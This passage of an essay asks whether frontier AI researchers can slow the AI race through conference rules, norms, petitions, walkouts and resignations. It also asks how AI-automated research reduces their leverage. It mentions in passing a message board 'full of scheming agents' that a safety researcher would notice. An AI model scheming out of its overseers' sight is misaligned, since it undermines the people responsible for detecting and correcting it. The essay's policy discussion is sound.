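Governments reason in much the same way. On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause" because China wouldn't, and added that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead on AI (Axios). After a summit that month, the two countries nevertheless announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).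 Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement mentioned this agreement (Voice of America). None of this limits the pace of research. Bessent may be right that China would not pause, but neither government has tested the other by offering to slow down under inspection. Bengio rejects the argument from rivalry altogether, because he thinks neither country is ready to build such systems safely.

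### Conference rules and professional norms

Researchers control their conferences. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical questions and possible consequences for society. Reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and researchers submitting theoretical work could write that the requirement did not apply to them. A year later the organizers replaced the statement with a checklist question about whether the paper discussed negative impacts, which authors may answer "no" if they give a reason.

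The requirement to write about consequences came too late to redirect much research, because researchers had already finished the work and wanted to publish it. An ethics board that reviewed projects before they started could do more, but AAAI's panel says AI research has rarely gone through such review, and it asks whether training a model on the whole web should require it. Conferences could also favour safety research by reserving places or prizes for it. These rules would mostly affect people who need publications, and a frontier company can release its most important model without submitting a paper.

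Professional norms apply more widely than rules because researchers keep them when they change jobs. Seth Baum (2016), who studies global catastrophes, proposed three changes that he thought would help with both present harms and superintelligence. He wanted the field to value technology for its benefit to society instead of for its own sake, which he expected to lead to more research on safety. He also wanted stronger links between AI experts and government. He thought these links were weak because computer scientists had little tradition of working on policy, many distrusted regulation, and companies paid too well.

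Ten years later, safety's share of papers at the leading conferences has risen a great deal, but the most admired work still makes AI more capable. So if somebody funds it, safety research can grow without the change of values that Baum thought would lead to it. Governments now talk to AI researchers far more than they did in 2016, but Baum's point about salaries has become stronger.

A norm also depends on people noticing when someone breaks it. The few dozen scientists who might have built a mirror cell mostly know one another, whereas the AI conference NeurIPS alone receives more than 21,000 submissions a year. Norms would be easier to maintain among the few thousand people who build frontier models, but they work out of public view for competing companies.

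### Petitions and the threat to leave

Employees have sometimes changed what their company does. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company helped the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to develop AI for weapons. The protest succeeded at first because the contract was small and Google could easily do without it. In February 2025 Google dropped the promise.

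When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. He returned within five days. The staff used their power to restore a chief executive, and many were about to sell shares whose value depended on the company's survival. But the episode shows that even the board of a frontier AI company can't ignore its researchers when nearly all of them act together.

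The July 2026 petition for tools to pace AI development contained no threat. Of its first 1,134 signers, 533 worked at Anthropic and 62 at Meta, according to the copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Nearly a quarter signed anonymously, which suggests some employees saw a risk in making even this mild request.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers at the frontier companies pledge to walk out together, but only once enough others have pledged to do the same. That way, nobody would have to give up a job for a protest that failed. The aim is for each researcher to prefer to act if the others do. The pledge might cover seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, and would begin with a survey of how many people were interested. One risk raised in the proposal is that Chinese researchers would be less willing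 or able to take part. People who have signed may also find reasons not to honour the pledge when it is time to walk out.

### Bengio's appeal and the reply to it

In a letter on 8 October 2026, Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies without waiting for anyone else. He addressed it to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He wrote that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He suspected that people at the companies were now reasoning the same way. In his view, their safety work does too little to slow the race, because it sometimes conflicts with the company's main aim of releasing the next model.

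He also conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that the public lacks. The usual reply to his appeal goes further, arguing that if cautious people leave, those who remain will run the company. Benton says many of his former colleagues at Anthropic feel trapped by this thought, because they can either stop and let less conscientious people take their places or carry on and risk taking part in enormous harm.

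In a hypothetical company of 1,000 researchers, 300 are seriously worried about catastrophe. If half of the worried researchers leave, their share of the staff falls from 30 percent to about 18 percent (150 of 850). If the company replaces those who left with people who aren't worried, the share falls to 15 percent and the company loses hardly any capacity. Every later argument about whether to delay a release will have fewer people on the cautious side.

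How well this reply works depends on the person's job. According to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data. When someone like him leaves, the company loses a person who was making AI more capable, and loses little safety work. The benefit to the world is much harder to see when the person who quits would have noticed a message board full of scheming agents. But an employee whose warnings never change a decision isn't protecting anyone by staying. Coxon, whom Bengio quotes, said many who stayed had accepted the race with "almost resignation" and were only trying to make their own part safe.

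Researchers who leave an AI company can still work in the field. Benton went to METR to assess AI companies from outside, partly because he doubts there will be the political will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see their most advanced work. Bengio wants people for LawZero and similar groups, so he has an interest in whether researchers leave, though a smaller one than the companies have. His case for leaving is stronger if those who leave have somewhere useful to go. Outside evaluators still depend on the companies for access, and METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards.

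Neither side can show that its advice works, because nobody has measured how often cautious employees change what a frontier company does. A researcher could test this in their own case by deciding in advance which warning the company must not ignore, telling a colleague, and leaving if the company ignores it. That would at least make it harder to keep finding reasons to stay.

### When AI does the research

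Researchers can pressure a company by threatening to leave only while it needs them. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" (Axios). Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated that in October the company's agents had completed, without help, 46 percent of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. People chose which tasks to assign, so this doesn't mean that agents did 46 percent of OpenAI's research.

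The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000, more than the roughly $400,000 a year that Anthropic advertises for entry-level jobs. OpenAI's costs are presumably below list prices, but a large and growing part of its research spending clearly goes to computing instead of people.

Suppose half of a company's researchers walked out. If people did all the research, the company would lose half of it. If AI did 26 percent of the research, which was Claude's estimated share at Anthropic in August, the company would lose 37 percent. If AI did 90 percent, the company would lose only 5 percent, and the walkout might have little effect.

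This calculation assumes that AI and human work simply add up. If AI could not choose the problems or judge the results, the few people who did so would be very hard to replace. They might have more power than researchers have today, at least until the next model could do their jobs. The share of research that AI does is therefore a poor guide to how much influence people have kept. We would need to know how badly the work would suffer without them.

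As AI agents take over the research, changing its direction becomes mainly a decision about how to use computing power. Scientists can spread a professional norm among themselves, but a company's agents will work on whatever it assigns them, as long as they behave as intended. A few executives at each company can reassign the agents and the chips they run on, and so can the boards, owners or governments with the power to overrule those executives.

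If AI systems did most of the research, fewer people would have to agree to change its direction. Berg's committee had to persuade scientists all over the world, whereas a chief executive could redirect most of a company's research within days, then reverse the decision a week later if a rival released something better. Other researchers would have little say in either decision, so those who want to use their collective power have a reason to use it soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.
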